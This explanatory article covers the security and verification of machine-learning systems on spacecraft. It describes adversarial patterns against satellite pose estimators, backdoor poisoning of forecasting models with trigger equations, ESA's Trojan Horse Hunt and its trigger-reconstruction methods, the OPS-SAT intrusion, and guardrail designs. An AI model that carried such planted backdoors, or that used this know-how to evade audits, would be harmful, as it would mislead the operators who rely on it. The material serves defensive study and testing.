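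An attacker could instead change how the satellite looks. Resolution is much less of an obstacle than for patterns on the ground. With the 640-pixel focal length from the earlier example, a panel 1 metre wide spans 11 pixels at 60 metres and 64 pixels at 10 metres. But a pattern on the satellite would have to work at every distance and angle and in changing sunlight, and someone would normally have to apply it before launch. That mostly limits the attack to the satellite's owner or builder. Neither has a reason to mislead a repair craft it has hired, but the owner of a military satellite might want to mislead a foreign inspector.

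An attacker might also project the pattern onto a satellite with light. In the ESA project, researchers projected the calculated pattern onto the scale model, and the detector was right only 80% of the time, compared with 96% for digital changes. The summary leaves out how far the projected pattern shifted the estimated pose, so the test shows that the detector did worse but doesn't establish whether the attack worked. A projector in orbit would also have to be bright enough for the pattern to show up in sunlight. Brightening one square metre of a satellite by 5% of full sunlight takes about 68 watts of light, aimed accurately from nearby.

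A satellite's owner who wants to keep an inspector away has easier options that require no knowledge of the network, such as turning the satellite, moving it or shining a bright lamp at the camera. On a servicing mission with a cooperative customer, ordinary glare is more likely than an attacker to cause a wrong pose estimate. An independent distance sensor would help against both.

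## Can a model be corrupted before it is installed or during an update?

Yes, anyone who can change a model's training data, training code or weights can corrupt it, and the corrupted model may still pass an ordinary accuracy test. Researchers have done this to forecasting models trained on real satellite telemetry, but there appears to be no public, confirmed case on a working satellite. The current version of *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 200 reported satellite security incidents up to 2026, but it still treats attacks on machine learning as a prospective threat.

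An attacker who corrupts the model needs to intervene only once, possibly months before launch and far from the spacecraft, whereas one who manipulates the camera's input has to do so again for every new picture.

### Who handles a model on its way to orbit

Telemetry passes through a ground station, a control centre and usually a data-processing centre before it becomes training data. Some missions rent ground stations from cloud companies, whose staff and software also handle the data. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026), an attacker could forge the data, alter them in transit or change them on a server.

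Because labelling satellite images is laborious, developers often use datasets or trained models from third parties. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) warns that both practices make an attack during training more likely. Checking the labels won't catch every attack. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences, describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker alters an image but keeps its correct label.

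During training, whoever writes the code or runs the computers also has access to the model. That may be another company, because many developers can't afford to train a large model themselves, as *DeBackdoor* (2025) notes. Tampering with shared training code requires the least access. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), the attacker never sees the data or the model's design but could reach more victims than by any other route.

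The supplier then delivers the model, sometimes inside a product that the customer can't inspect. Thummala and colleagues point out that developers of flight software often can't read the source code of the commercial components they buy. The developers also may not know how a model inside one of these components was trained.

Uploading a model requires authority to command the spacecraft. The people who prepare and approve the file have access at this stage, and so does anyone who has broken into the systems they use.

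A model can be corrupted at any of these stages each time it is retrained. An operator who retrains a fault detector every month exposes it to that risk 60 times in five years. If several satellites train one model together, a corrupted satellite can pass its changes to the others.

*SATversary* (2025) examines software that recognises a satellite by the quirks of its radio transmitter and updates its stored example of the signal as new messages arrive. An attacker who has the model's weights and the stored example can shift that example little by little until the software accepts the attacker's transmitter as genuine. In a subtler version of the attack, the software still accepts the real satellite too, so operators have less reason to look for a problem.

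### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Clumsy poisoning makes a model worse in general, and a test will show it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. If x is an ordinary input with the correct answer y, and x′ is the same input with the trigger added, then

f(x) = y, but f(x′) = the attacker's chosen answer

Suppose someone trains a cloud filter to discard any clear scene that contains a certain arrangement of bright squares. If none of the 10,000 test pictures contains that arrangement, the filter can score the same as it would without this backdoor. Testing it on a million pictures would not help unless at least one contained the arrangement.

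Checking the model against its own training data doesn't help either. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) explains that the model does well on this data because it has learned the attacker's labels along with the genuine ones. Models other than classifiers are also vulnerable. *6DAttack* (2025) planted backdoors in networks that estimate the pose of objects, though it didn't test spacecraft. Without the trigger, the networks were about as accurate as untouched ones.

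### The Trojan Horse Hunt

ESA ran a public competition on this problem from 29 May to 29 August 2025, in which 217 teams tried to reconstruct triggers hidden in 45 forecasting models. The models were all N-HiTS, a type that is a candidate for operational use at ESA's control centre. Each had 12.7 million weights, took 400 time steps from three channels of ESA-ADB's Mission 1 as input and predicted the next 400. At ten minutes a step, 400 steps nominally cover 2.8 days, though ESA had disguised the real timing.

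The organisers first trained a clean model on all 14 years of data. To plant a trigger, they split the last tenth of the data into three equal parts. They left the first part clean, added the trigger to the second at regular intervals, and fine-tuned the clean model on both. They used the third part, which also contained the trigger, to test whether the backdoor worked.

The poisoned data therefore made up only one thirtieth of the whole training set, with perhaps 50 or 60 copies of the trigger. But it made up half of the data used for the update, and the update is what an inspector would examine.

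Each trigger T was 75 steps long and covered three channels, which makes 225 numbers. With f_c for the clean model, f_p for the poisoned one and X for a stretch of normal telemetry, the intended behaviour was

f_p(X) ≈ f_c(X)

f_p(X + T) ≈ f_c(X) + T

The two models make nearly the same forecast unless the input contains the trigger, in which case the poisoned model adds a copy of the trigger to its forecast. For example, if the trigger is a small wave in one channel, the poisoned model predicts another such wave.

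Kotowski and colleagues warn that an attacker could choose the telemetry pattern of a real manoeuvre and make the model predict that manoeuvre repeatedly. They write that, in the worst case, the spacecraft could repeatedly enter safe mode, shutting down all but essential functions. This would require software or an operator to act on the forecast. But an attacker who chooses a pattern that the satellite will produce anyway needs no further access after poisoning the model.

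The organisers discarded triggers that they couldn't plant properly, so the competition doesn't show how often such an attack fails.

### How the teams searched

Nobody could try every possible trigger. Even if each of the 225 numbers had only ten possible values, there would be 10²²⁵ combinations. The organisers' baseline method instead starts from a blank pattern δ and adjusts it to make this sum as low as possible:

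−1.5 × D(δ) + 2 × C(δ) − 0.5 × ‖δ‖

D measures how much adding δ to the telemetry changes the forecast. C is the difference between the new forecast and the telemetry with δ added, so it is small when the forecast follows the pattern. The last term rewards larger patterns, because the search might otherwise settle on a blank one.

The winner, AmbrosM from Switzerland, began with 35 simple shapes, such as steps and square waves. The program kept the most promising one for each model, tried 16 kinds of small change and refined the result with gradients. It then used the model's own response as the next guess:

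new δ = f_p(X + δ) − f_p(X)

If δ is the true trigger, the equations for the backdoor imply that the response is also T, so the guess stops changing. But a blank pattern also produces a blank response and passes this test. To avoid choosing a blank pattern, AmbrosM's earlier steps scored each candidate by dividing the strength of the model's response by a measure of how badly the model copied the pattern.

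ESA Sports, an Indian team, came second. Its program started with 100 random patterns and combined and mutated the best of them over 50 generations. Its final smoothing step removed noise but also blurred jagged triggers. Both teams tested their guesses at several positions in the telemetry, which made the results much more accurate.

The score is the average error across the 225 numbers, as a share of the trigger's range, and a perfect score is 0. The final ranking used 30 of the 45 models.

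| Entry | Average error | Computing time for all 45 models |
|---|---|---|
| Blank patterns | 0.173 | – |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Most-copied public entry | 0.098 | 7 hours 9 minutes |
| Shotte (third) | 0.057 | Not published |
| ESA Sports (second) | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| AmbrosM (first) | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

Only half the teams did better than a blank entry. A blank entry scored fairly well because 17 of the 30 triggers affected a single channel, so at least 150 of the 225 numbers in each of those were zero. The top three entries were much closer to the real triggers, but Shotte missed one trigger entirely and seems to have capped the height of most others.

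### What a real auditor wouldn't know

Participants had the clean model and its training data. This is realistic if an operator is checking an update to a model it already trusts. They didn't have the poisoned data, which an auditor may also lack if a subcontractor trained the model or the training took place on board.

Other help given to participants was less realistic. The original description, *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2025), told them how long the triggers were, that each was added to normal telemetry, and that the model responded with a copy of the trigger. It also included a worked example. Teams could submit three entries a day and see their score on 15 of the models, whereas an auditor gets no score.

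AmbrosM also assumed that people had drawn the triggers and chosen simple shapes. This was mostly true, although the method also recovered a random oscillation that the organisers had included to defeat such guesses.

An unknown trigger length might be manageable. AmbrosM's search took about 17 minutes per model, so repeating it for every length from 10 to 200 steps would take a little over two days per model. An unknown response is harder to deal with, because a search for copies of the trigger would miss a model that reacts to a voltage pattern by hiding a temperature rise a day later.

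The competition also had too few clean models to estimate how often these methods would find a trigger that isn't there. Only one of the 45 models, number 37, had no backdoor, and the description gave participants no reason to expect this. The correct answer was a blank, and 170 teams had at least one entry that got it right. ESA Sports entered the blank by hand because its search never settled on a pattern.

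### When a new routine resembles a trigger

If operators start running a heater in pairs of cycles, with the second a day after the first, a retrained forecasting model will learn that one cycle predicts another. An auditor who compares it with the old model will find an input pattern that makes the retrained model forecast a copy of that pattern, just as a backdoor would.

The model's behaviour doesn't distinguish the two cases, but the command log shows that somebody ordered the heater cycles. Changes in the spacecraft's environment or a particular manoeuvre can leave similar traces. ESA therefore asked teams to reconstruct the triggers, not just say whether a model had one, because an engineer who sees the pattern may recognise it as routine. An attacker could exploit this by making the trigger look routine.

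### An attack on simulated NASA flight software

In a Cornell-led study, Thummala and colleagues staged two attacks in a simulation that used NASA's Core Flight System, open-source software flown on missions such as the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter.

The first target was a small model that predicted one component of a landing vehicle's change in velocity. The researchers had trained it on sensor data from a flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket. They assumed that the attacker had already broken into ground systems and could rewrite the spacecraft's storage. Their malware then raised the learning rate η and retrained the model. The learning rate sets the size of each correction to the weights θ:

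new θ = θ − η × ∇J

Here ∇J is the gradient of the model's error. If the learning rate η is too large, every correction overshoots and the errors grow. The mean squared error was about 0 at a learning rate of 0.001. After the malware set the rate between 0.5 and 0.9, the error was between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 8.8 × 10²⁵.

Thummala and colleagues call this poisoning, although they changed a setting and left the training data alone. Unlike a backdoor, which is designed to go unnoticed, the attack made the typical prediction wrong by up to 9 trillion units, an error that even a simple plausibility check would catch. The model was fragile even without malware, with an error of 3 × 10²² at a rate of only 0.05. They conclude that the attack totally compromised navigation, but they measured the model's predictions, not the path of a simulated vehicle.

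In the second attack, the researchers corrupted the model's input by adding random noise to frames from the Perseverance rover's landing video. The model, a crater detector that stood in for the rover's real landing system, stopped finding craters. To do this in flight, an attacker would need malicious software between the camera and the model. Thummala and colleagues expect attackers who control a spacecraft's command system to prefer blunter methods, such as erasing the model.

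### The OPS-SAT demonstration

The simulation assumed access to the spacecraft. In 2023, four Thales researchers gained such access on a real satellite, ESA's flying laboratory OPS-SAT. They uploaded software that looked harmless and later used it to reach controls normally closed to experimenters. According to ESA, they replaced a picture from the satellite's camera and turned the satellite away from its planned direction. Thales (2023) says the team could also mask chosen areas in pictures and hide its activity from ESA.

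The conditions favoured the team. ESA knew of the attack in advance and supervised it, gave the researchers inside information and let them practise on an identical copy of the satellite. ESA also says that none of its other satellites lets outside teams run software this way.

Neither account mentions a machine-learning model. But a model's weights are stored data, so an intruder who can replace a picture could presumably replace them too. Peled and colleagues note that satellite payloads often contain third-party software, so the risk extends beyond laboratories like OPS-SAT.

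### Is poisoning the greatest risk?

*Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, presented in February 2026 by Shigol, Peled and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University, ranks poisoning above all other attacks on satellites' models. The team scored possible attacks on five uses of machine learning taken from the research literature, but didn't carry out any attacks. Their tool, FRAME, combines a questionnaire with success rates from published experiments.

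The paper adapts FRAME to space by adding weights for how exposed a model is. Low orbit has a weight of 1.0 and geostationary orbit 0.7, while a ground system has 0.7 and a satellite's core systems 0.1. The paper calls these values heuristic and reports that poisoning still ranked first with other values, but the two variations it describes changed only the orbit weights.

The often-quoted average of 8.42 is for one specific kind of poisoning, which was among the top five attacks in four of the five uses. The corresponding attack on a finished model's inputs averaged 7.99, but over only two uses. Some of that gap may come from which uses were included. Apart from beamforming, telemetry is the only use with a score for every type of attack, and there input attacks scored slightly higher than poisoning (6.80 against 6.73).

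The abstract describes anti-jamming and telemetry-based fault detection as especially vulnerable, but the heatmap of scores contradicts this. For attacks that make a model give wrong answers, these were the two lowest scores:

| Use of machine learning | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Beamforming (steering radio beams) | 9.03 |
| Frequency allocation | 8.93 |
| Detecting abnormal radio traffic | 8.34 |
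| Telemetry-based fault detection | 7.23 |
| Anti-jamming | 6.97 |

The discussion doesn't explain the contradiction. Beamforming ranked first even though its satellite was in geostationary orbit, which is weighted as the least exposed, so other inputs must have raised its score. The ranking is too uncertain for an operator to use in deciding which model to protect first. The recommendation of secure data and retraining for all five uses doesn't depend on the ranking.

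### Provenance, signatures and rollback

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from and who has changed it. If an operator keeps a protected copy of the telemetry as it arrived, subtracting that copy from the training data shows any later changes. In the Trojan Horse Hunt, the difference would have been the trigger, repeated dozens of times. The comparison wouldn't expose telemetry that an attacker had forged before it arrived.

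The operator can protect the finished model by digitally signing the file, so that the spacecraft rejects it if even one bit has changed since. Repeating the check whenever the weights are loaded would also reveal tampering in storage and bits flipped by radiation. But a signature shows only who approved the file, so a model poisoned by the supplier before signing would still pass the check. Any search for backdoors therefore has to happen before the operator signs.

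A corrupted update is hard to detect by comparing its forecasts with a clean model's, because the two will be almost the same on normal telemetry. An auditor can compare the weights instead. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that this reveals some edits to language models, but it may not reveal all of them. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a difference alone doesn't prove tampering. Kotowski and colleagues had expected some leading teams to compare weights, but none of those that disclosed their methods did. It is unclear whether the idea failed or nobody tried it.

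An operator with trusted data and enough computing power can train its own model instead of relying on one that may already be corrupted. Thummala and colleagues also advise against using open models straight from the internet. That advice would be difficult to follow for teams that rely on general-purpose models such as Gemma, which they couldn't afford to train themselves.

ESA easily rolled OPS-SAT back to its previous software because the whole experiment had stayed in working memory, which a reset erased. Corrupted weights in permanent storage would remain after a reset, so a spacecraft needs a protected copy of an older model and a way to switch to it that the new model can't block.

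Shigol and colleagues recommend keeping every update reversible. But rolling back helps only if someone has noticed a problem and the older model is clean. A backdoor in the supplier's first delivery could remain in every later version. For essential functions, Shigol and colleagues also suggest a fallback that uses fixed rules instead of a trained model.

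## How is a learned controller tested before it flies?

Engineers first let the controller steer a simulated spacecraft, usually thousands of times. They then replace simulated parts with real ones, a few at a time, until only the flight itself is still simulated. These tests find many mistakes, but engineers run the most realistic ones least often, too few times to show that failures are rare.

### Why checking the code is not enough

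Conventional verification checks that code meets written requirements. If a heater must switch on below 5 °C, an engineer can find and read the lines responsible, then test them with temperatures above and below the limit.

A trained controller can have flawless code and still turn a satellite the wrong way, because its behavior also depends on its weights. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that turned the University of Würzburg's small satellite InnoCube. The network has 39 inputs and three hidden layers of 64 neurons, which makes about 11,000 weights. Its code only multiplies, adds and applies a fixed curve, so a single test input runs practically all of it. Code coverage, the share of code that the tests have run, is a common measure of thoroughness, but here it is close to 100% after one test.

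Testing the controller on recorded data isn't enough either. Suppose a satellite points 10° to the right of its target. Every second, the controller measures the error and orders a turn that would cancel it, but each turn takes two seconds to show up in the measurements. The controller orders a turn of 10° left, measures the same error a second later and orders another 10° left. The first turn brings the satellite onto its target and the second carries it 10° past. The errors run 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, then repeat indefinitely.

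Each order was right for the measurement it answered, so a test that played back these measurements from a recording would find nothing wrong. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the satellite after every order and works out the next measurement from the result. The swinging then appears within seconds. (Ordering a turn every two seconds instead of every second would cure it.)

### Remote Agent, 1999

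Earlier autonomous software without neural networks posed the same difficulty. In May 1999, NASA let one such program, Remote Agent, run the probe Deep Space 1 for a few days. One part of the program made plans, another carried them out and a third diagnosed faults.

On the second day, the part of the software that carried out plans stopped, and the probe's ion engine stayed on when it should have shut down. Two processes had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. A process would check whether an event had happened and, if it hadn't, go to sleep until it did. If the event happened between the check and the sleep, the process missed it and never woke. On the ground, the software had gone through this sequence thousands of times without deadlocking.

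### From simulator to orbit: the Sun-avoiding CubeSat

The best-documented recent case is the network that AFRL flew in 2026. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes its path from training to orbit. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space, led the work.

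The satellite was a 6U CubeSat, about the size of a large shoebox. It had to point a sensor to within 30° of a chosen direction while keeping it at least 45° away from the Sun. These aims conflict whenever the Sun comes near the chosen direction. The network picked the attitudes (orientations), and the satellite's attitude control board turned the satellite to them.

| Stage | Real parts | Simulated parts | Runs |
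|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook simulation | None | Everything, with simple physics | Thousands |
| Detailed simulation | None | Everything, modelled on the actual satellite | Not published |
| Processor in the loop | Flight processor | The rest of the satellite and its motion | 10 |
| Hardware in the loop | Flight processor, a twin of the control board, reaction wheels | The satellite's motion | 8 |
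| Orbit | Everything | Nothing | One published comparison |

The network learned by reinforcement learning in the textbook simulation, and the team then stress-tested it there in two ways. Combinatorial testing tries many combinations of conditions, and adaptive stress testing uses a search program to find conditions that make the controller fail. Both methods find rare failures much faster than random trials. But the tests used the same model as the training, so a network that had learned to exploit an error in that model could have passed.

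Hobbs and colleagues describe two faults, both found in the processor tests. The network was sending new commands before the satellite had settled from the last turn, so the team made it send them less often. The calculation of the attitude commands also contained an error. Both faults seem to lie in how the network's decisions reached the satellite, and a test of the network alone could easily have missed them.

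In the hardware tests, the team did not inject faults such as a failed wheel or sensor, or measure the force the wheels actually produced. It also skipped a stage in which robots imitate the satellite's motion in a laboratory, mainly because the controller didn't use a camera.

In orbit, the network turned the sensor away as the Sun approached. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the sensor was more than 30° from its target, so the satellite no longer met the pointing requirement, but the sensor stayed at least 45° from the Sun. This was the correct response, but the onboard watchdog and guardrails were running in shadow mode, so they could not have intervened if the network had made a mistake.

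The ground results matched the flight closely, with attitude typically differing by less than 5°. The largest differences came while the satellite was settling after big turns. A 5° difference matters little when the sensor is 70° from the Sun, but a good deal when it is 47° away.

Hobbs and colleagues produced the ground results for this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, because nobody can know a satellite's exact attitude and rotation days in advance. The match therefore shows that the simulators can reproduce a flight when its starting conditions are known. It doesn't show that the team predicted the flight, although the paper concludes that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. A stricter test would be to publish a range of expected results before launch and check whether the flight stayed within it.

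Pointing is also a fairly low-risk test of a learned controller. A badly pointed satellite may lose power or radio contact for a while, but a wrong thruster command can cause a collision. The network grew out of STARS, an AFRL programme that, according to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025), was developing networks to control several satellites at once for satellite servicing. A successful pointing test is weak evidence that a network can do that work.

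### What the counts can prove

If a controller fails in a share p of runs, the chance that it passes n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n passes is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all passed | Where the number comes from | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
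|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published flight comparison | 95% |
| 8 | Hardware in the loop | 31% |
| 10 | Processor in the loop | 26% |
| 3,000 | An assumed figure for "thousands" of simulations | 0.1% |

So even if all eight hardware runs were perfect, the controller might still fail almost one time in three. With one failure in the eight, the bound would rise to 47%. Eight runs are too few to rule out failure rates this high, though they don't show that such rates are likely.

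The bounds also rest on assumptions that favor the controller. Hobbs and colleagues report how many tests they ran, but not how many the controller passed, and the processor tests led to changes. Strictly, the count restarts at zero after every change, because the earlier runs tested a different system. The formula also assumes that the runs are a random sample of the situations the satellite will meet. Stress tests are deliberately not a random sample, so they are good for finding faults but can't be used in this calculation.

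To bring the bound below 0.1% with real hardware, the team would need 2,995 runs without a failure. Real wheels can only be tested in real time, so at one 90-minute orbit per run, the tests would take 187 days without a break. For future missions, Hobbs and colleagues recommend rapid trials in the textbook simulation, a focused set of processor tests, and hardware tests only for high-risk situations or final designs. This is a sensible way to find faults on a limited budget, but it leaves the hardware bound high.

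### Why simulated runs don't fully count

The 3,000 simulated runs can't be counted with the eight on hardware as if they were the same kind of test, because a simulation can't reveal a failure whose cause it leaves out, however many times it is run. DART's simulation had this limit because it modeled the GPS receiver as perfect.

The Würzburg flight, for example, used InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that went into orbit in January 2025. Its network sets the torque of three reaction wheels once a second. The final round of training lasted a billion steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight. The team also varied the simulated satellite's resistance to rotation by up to 15% on each axis and the error in its magnetic compensation by up to 25%. This is called domain randomisation, and the hope is that the real satellite will fall within the simulated range.

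The real wheels behaved in ways that had not occurred in those 32 years. Each wheel did not respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds after being switched on. Near zero speed, the wheels sometimes stopped responding, and their speed readings could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute.

The controller coped. In two planned series in December 2025, it made 13 turns and settled to within 1° on every axis each time. If we treat these as independent trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 21%. But it was slower than the simulator had suggested. One series included the same commanded turn six times:

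| | Time to settle within 1°, six repeats |
|---|---|
| Simulation | 36 to 38 seconds |
| Orbit | 44 to 96 seconds |

The simulator got both the average and the spread wrong. If the mission had required the satellite to settle within a minute, the controller would have passed all six simulated turns but failed four of the six in orbit.

The 1° figure also depends on how the team measured it. InnoCube has no star tracker, so the experiment estimated the satellite's attitude by adding up gyroscope readings, and the controller used the same estimate. If the gyroscopes had a leftover error of 0.02° per second, the satellite would turn 1.2° away from its target in a minute while the telemetry showed it holding still. The results therefore show how well the controller followed its sensors, which is what the team set out to test, but not where the satellite actually pointed.

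InnoCube's ordinary controller settled within 1° in only five of 13 comparable turns, but in all 13 when the researchers relaxed the limit to 2°. Comparing it with the learned controller isn't fair, because engineers had tuned it by hand for a mission whose strictest accuracy requirement was 17°. Djebko and colleagues present it only as a reference.

The network also changed between flights. The first successful turn, on 30 October 2025, used an earlier version trained without the strict limits on rotation and wheel speed that operators imposed after launch. The team then retrained it with those limits, so the October success, though encouraging, came from a different set of weights than the 13 turns in December.

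### Which flight was first?

Djebko and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no AI-based attitude controller had oriented a spacecraft in orbit before theirs. An earlier project, HOPAS, planned to do so on ESA's OPS-SAT, but its full AI control never got beyond simulation and ground tests. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) calls the flight a world first without that qualification. The news report *Orbiting satellite uses AI to reorient itself* suggests that this might be the first time a satellite controlled its own orientation, which satellites have done with conventional software for decades.

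In its July 2026 announcement, AFRL calls the flight a "pivotal shift" from AI that manages sensors to AI that commands the spacecraft's orientation, but doesn't claim it was a first. The news site Infobae reported it as the first time that AI had directly controlled an essential function of a spacecraft, which can't be right if the Würzburg flight took place as described. Hobbs and colleagues themselves cite the Würzburg demonstration.

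The two networks also differed in that Würzburg's commanded the wheels directly, while AFRL's chose where to point and left the wheels to the control board. Würzburg's wasn't the first reinforcement-learning controller of any kind in space either. GovCIO Media's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space* describes a May 2025 test in which the US Naval Research Laboratory controlled an Astrobee robot inside the International Space Station. Würzburg's narrower claim, about satellite attitude control, still seems to hold.

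### Proof instead of samples

Formal verification tries to prove that a requirement holds for every possible input, not just the ones tested. It has a good record with some conventional software. Before Remote Agent flew, NASA researchers examined part of its code with a model checker, a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified copy of the software. They found several errors, including one of the same kind as the error that later caused the deadlock, which was in a part they hadn't checked.

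For a neural network, the task is to find limits on the output. Take a tiny network whose input x is the pointing error, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and whose output y is the strength of the command to a wheel:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. A verifier can start by finding the range of each neuron separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which is too high to prove the requirement. But one of the neurons is always 0, so the verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the problem at x = 0. If x is zero or more, h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement is proved.

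Each neuron of this kind can be on or off, so each additional one can double the number of cases. A network with 192 of them, as many hidden neurons as Würzburg's has, could have up to 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Good verifiers dismiss most cases without examining them one by one, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially. (Würzburg's neurons follow a smooth curve instead of switching on and off, so a verifier would also have to approximate the curve.)

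Even a complete proof of this kind covers only one decision. To prove that the satellite never points at the Sun, a verifier has to start with all the attitudes and rotation rates the satellite might have, work out every state it could reach one second later, and repeat. It usually can't describe these sets exactly, so it surrounds them with simpler, slightly larger ones. If each step makes the set 5% wider than it should be, the set is about 130 times too wide after 100 steps. By then it probably includes states that break the requirement but that the real satellite could never reach. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that formal methods remain limited to few variables and short periods, and are therefore impractical for complex spacecraft control.

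One way round the problem is to look for a certificate, a function V of the spacecraft's state that falls with every step the controller takes:

V(next state) ≤ V(current state) − ε

If a verifier proves this for all permitted states outside the goal, with ε above zero and V never negative, the spacecraft can't continue forever without reaching the goal. The verifier has to examine only one step. Mandal and colleagues (2024), cited by Hobbs and colleagues, describe such certificates for a learned controller in a simplified docking task. They also tried several methods that follow the spacecraft step by step, but these failed to give the guarantees they wanted. Finding a suitable V is hard, and gets harder as the number of variables grows.

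Vision networks are harder still to verify, because nobody can write down a formula for "every picture in which this satellite appears". A verifier can prove that no pixel change below a certain size alters the network's answer to one particular picture, but the proof covers only that picture and slight variations of it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) mentions an underwater vehicle whose developers verified networks that label sonar images, along with some aspects of the whole vehicle's behavior. Comparable proofs for a vision network on an operational spacecraft are hard to find.

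Any proof also depends on a model of the spacecraft. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for grasping space debris. Its developers wrote 20 formal requirements and combined proofs with monitoring while the arm was running. The physical hardware could not meet some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. A proof about InnoCube that assumed its wheels always followed commands would have been valid but wrong about the first 20 seconds after the wheels were switched on.

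## What can catch a wrong decision in flight?

A separate, simpler program can check a controller's commands and change or replace unsafe ones before the spacecraft carries them out. This is runtime assurance, and engineers often call the program a guardrail. Guardrails have worked well in simulation, but they depend on correct sensor data, and there is little published evidence of how well they work in orbit. Operators on the ground are usually too slow to step in during a fast manoeuvre.

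### How a guardrail works

Each time the controller issues a command, the guardrail goes through three steps:

1. It uses a model of the vehicle to predict the state the command would lead to.
2. It checks whether the vehicle could still avoid every forbidden state from there.
3. If so, it passes the command on unchanged. If not, it adjusts the command or switches to a backup controller.

The second step is needed because a spacecraft can be in trouble before it breaks any rule. For example, a spacecraft that needs 12 metres to stop will hit a docking port 5 metres away, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

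The guardrail doesn't depend on how the controller reaches its decisions, so engineers don't have to verify the guardrail again whenever they change the controller, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). This suits neural networks, which engineers often retrain and can't fully verify. But the guardrail is meant to add to confidence in the controller, not replace it.

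The same tutorial describes a case from aviation. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, a guardrail called Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled the jet out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

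### A docking example

Suppose a spacecraft is a distance d from a docking port and closing at speed v, and its thrusters can slow it by at most a. It needs v²/(2a) to stop, so it is safe as long as

h = d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

A spacecraft approaching a port at 0.5 m/s with braking of 0.01 m/s² needs 0.25/0.02 = 12.5 metres to stop. At 15 metres from the port, it has a margin h of 2.5 metres. At 12 metres, the margin is −0.5 metres, and the spacecraft will hit the port at 0.1 m/s even if it brakes fully at once. Doubling the speed to 1 m/s would raise the stopping distance to 50 metres.

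A switching guardrail either passes the command or replaces it completely. If the controller orders the spacecraft to coast for one second at 12.8 metres, the spacecraft would reach 12.3 metres, where it could no longer stop in time, so the guardrail orders full braking instead. Near the boundary, the guardrail may switch rapidly between the two controllers and wear out the thrusters. Engineers can prevent this by latching it, so that the backup stays in control until the spacecraft meets a set condition.

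A filtering guardrail changes the command as little as possible. It uses a control barrier condition, which limits how fast the margin may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

Far from the boundary, the margin may shrink quickly. At the boundary, where h is 0, it may not shrink at all. If u is the acceleration towards the port, the margin changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/a), so the condition becomes

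u ≤ a × (γh/v − 1)

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem. It finds the u that minimises (u − u_desired)² while meeting this condition and staying between −a and a. With γ set to 0.1 per second and the spacecraft moving at 0.5 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to port | Margin h | Most forward command allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 m | 10 m | Full acceleration |
| 17.5 m | 5 m | Coasting |
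| 15 m | 2.5 m | Half braking |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | Full braking |

At 15 metres, the filter changes a command for full acceleration to half braking but leaves a command for 80% braking unchanged. Engineers choose γ, and a higher value makes the filter intervene later but more sharply. With γ at 0.2 per second, for example, the spacecraft could still coast at 15 metres.

When a constraint is too complicated for a formula like h, the guardrail can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends somewhere safe. The prediction becomes less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

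In the docking example, the guardrail only prevents a collision, without trying to complete the docking. Hobbs and colleagues call this recovery in their paper on AFRL's CubeSat. It suits a good controller that makes an occasional mistake. In reversion, which suits a controller that operators no longer trust, the guardrail hands the whole job to a simpler controller, such as a set of fixed rules, that can also finish the mission.

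### Results from STARS

AFRL's STARS programme combined guardrails with learned controllers for groups of satellites that inspect another satellite. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) simulated five small spacecraft around a target and compared one central filter that controlled all five with a separate filter on each.

They ran 2,000 simulations of 500 seconds each. The central filter satisfied every constraint in every run, while the separate filters failed in 181 runs (9.05%). All the failures came from one rule, which required each spacecraft to stay out of positions where its sensor would face the Sun if it turned to look at one of the others. Each filter assumed that its spacecraft could use full thrust to obey this rule, but sometimes another constraint limited the thrust available. The other spacecraft's filters had no information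 about this conflict, so they didn't make room. When the researchers removed the rule, the separate filters also passed all 2,000 runs.

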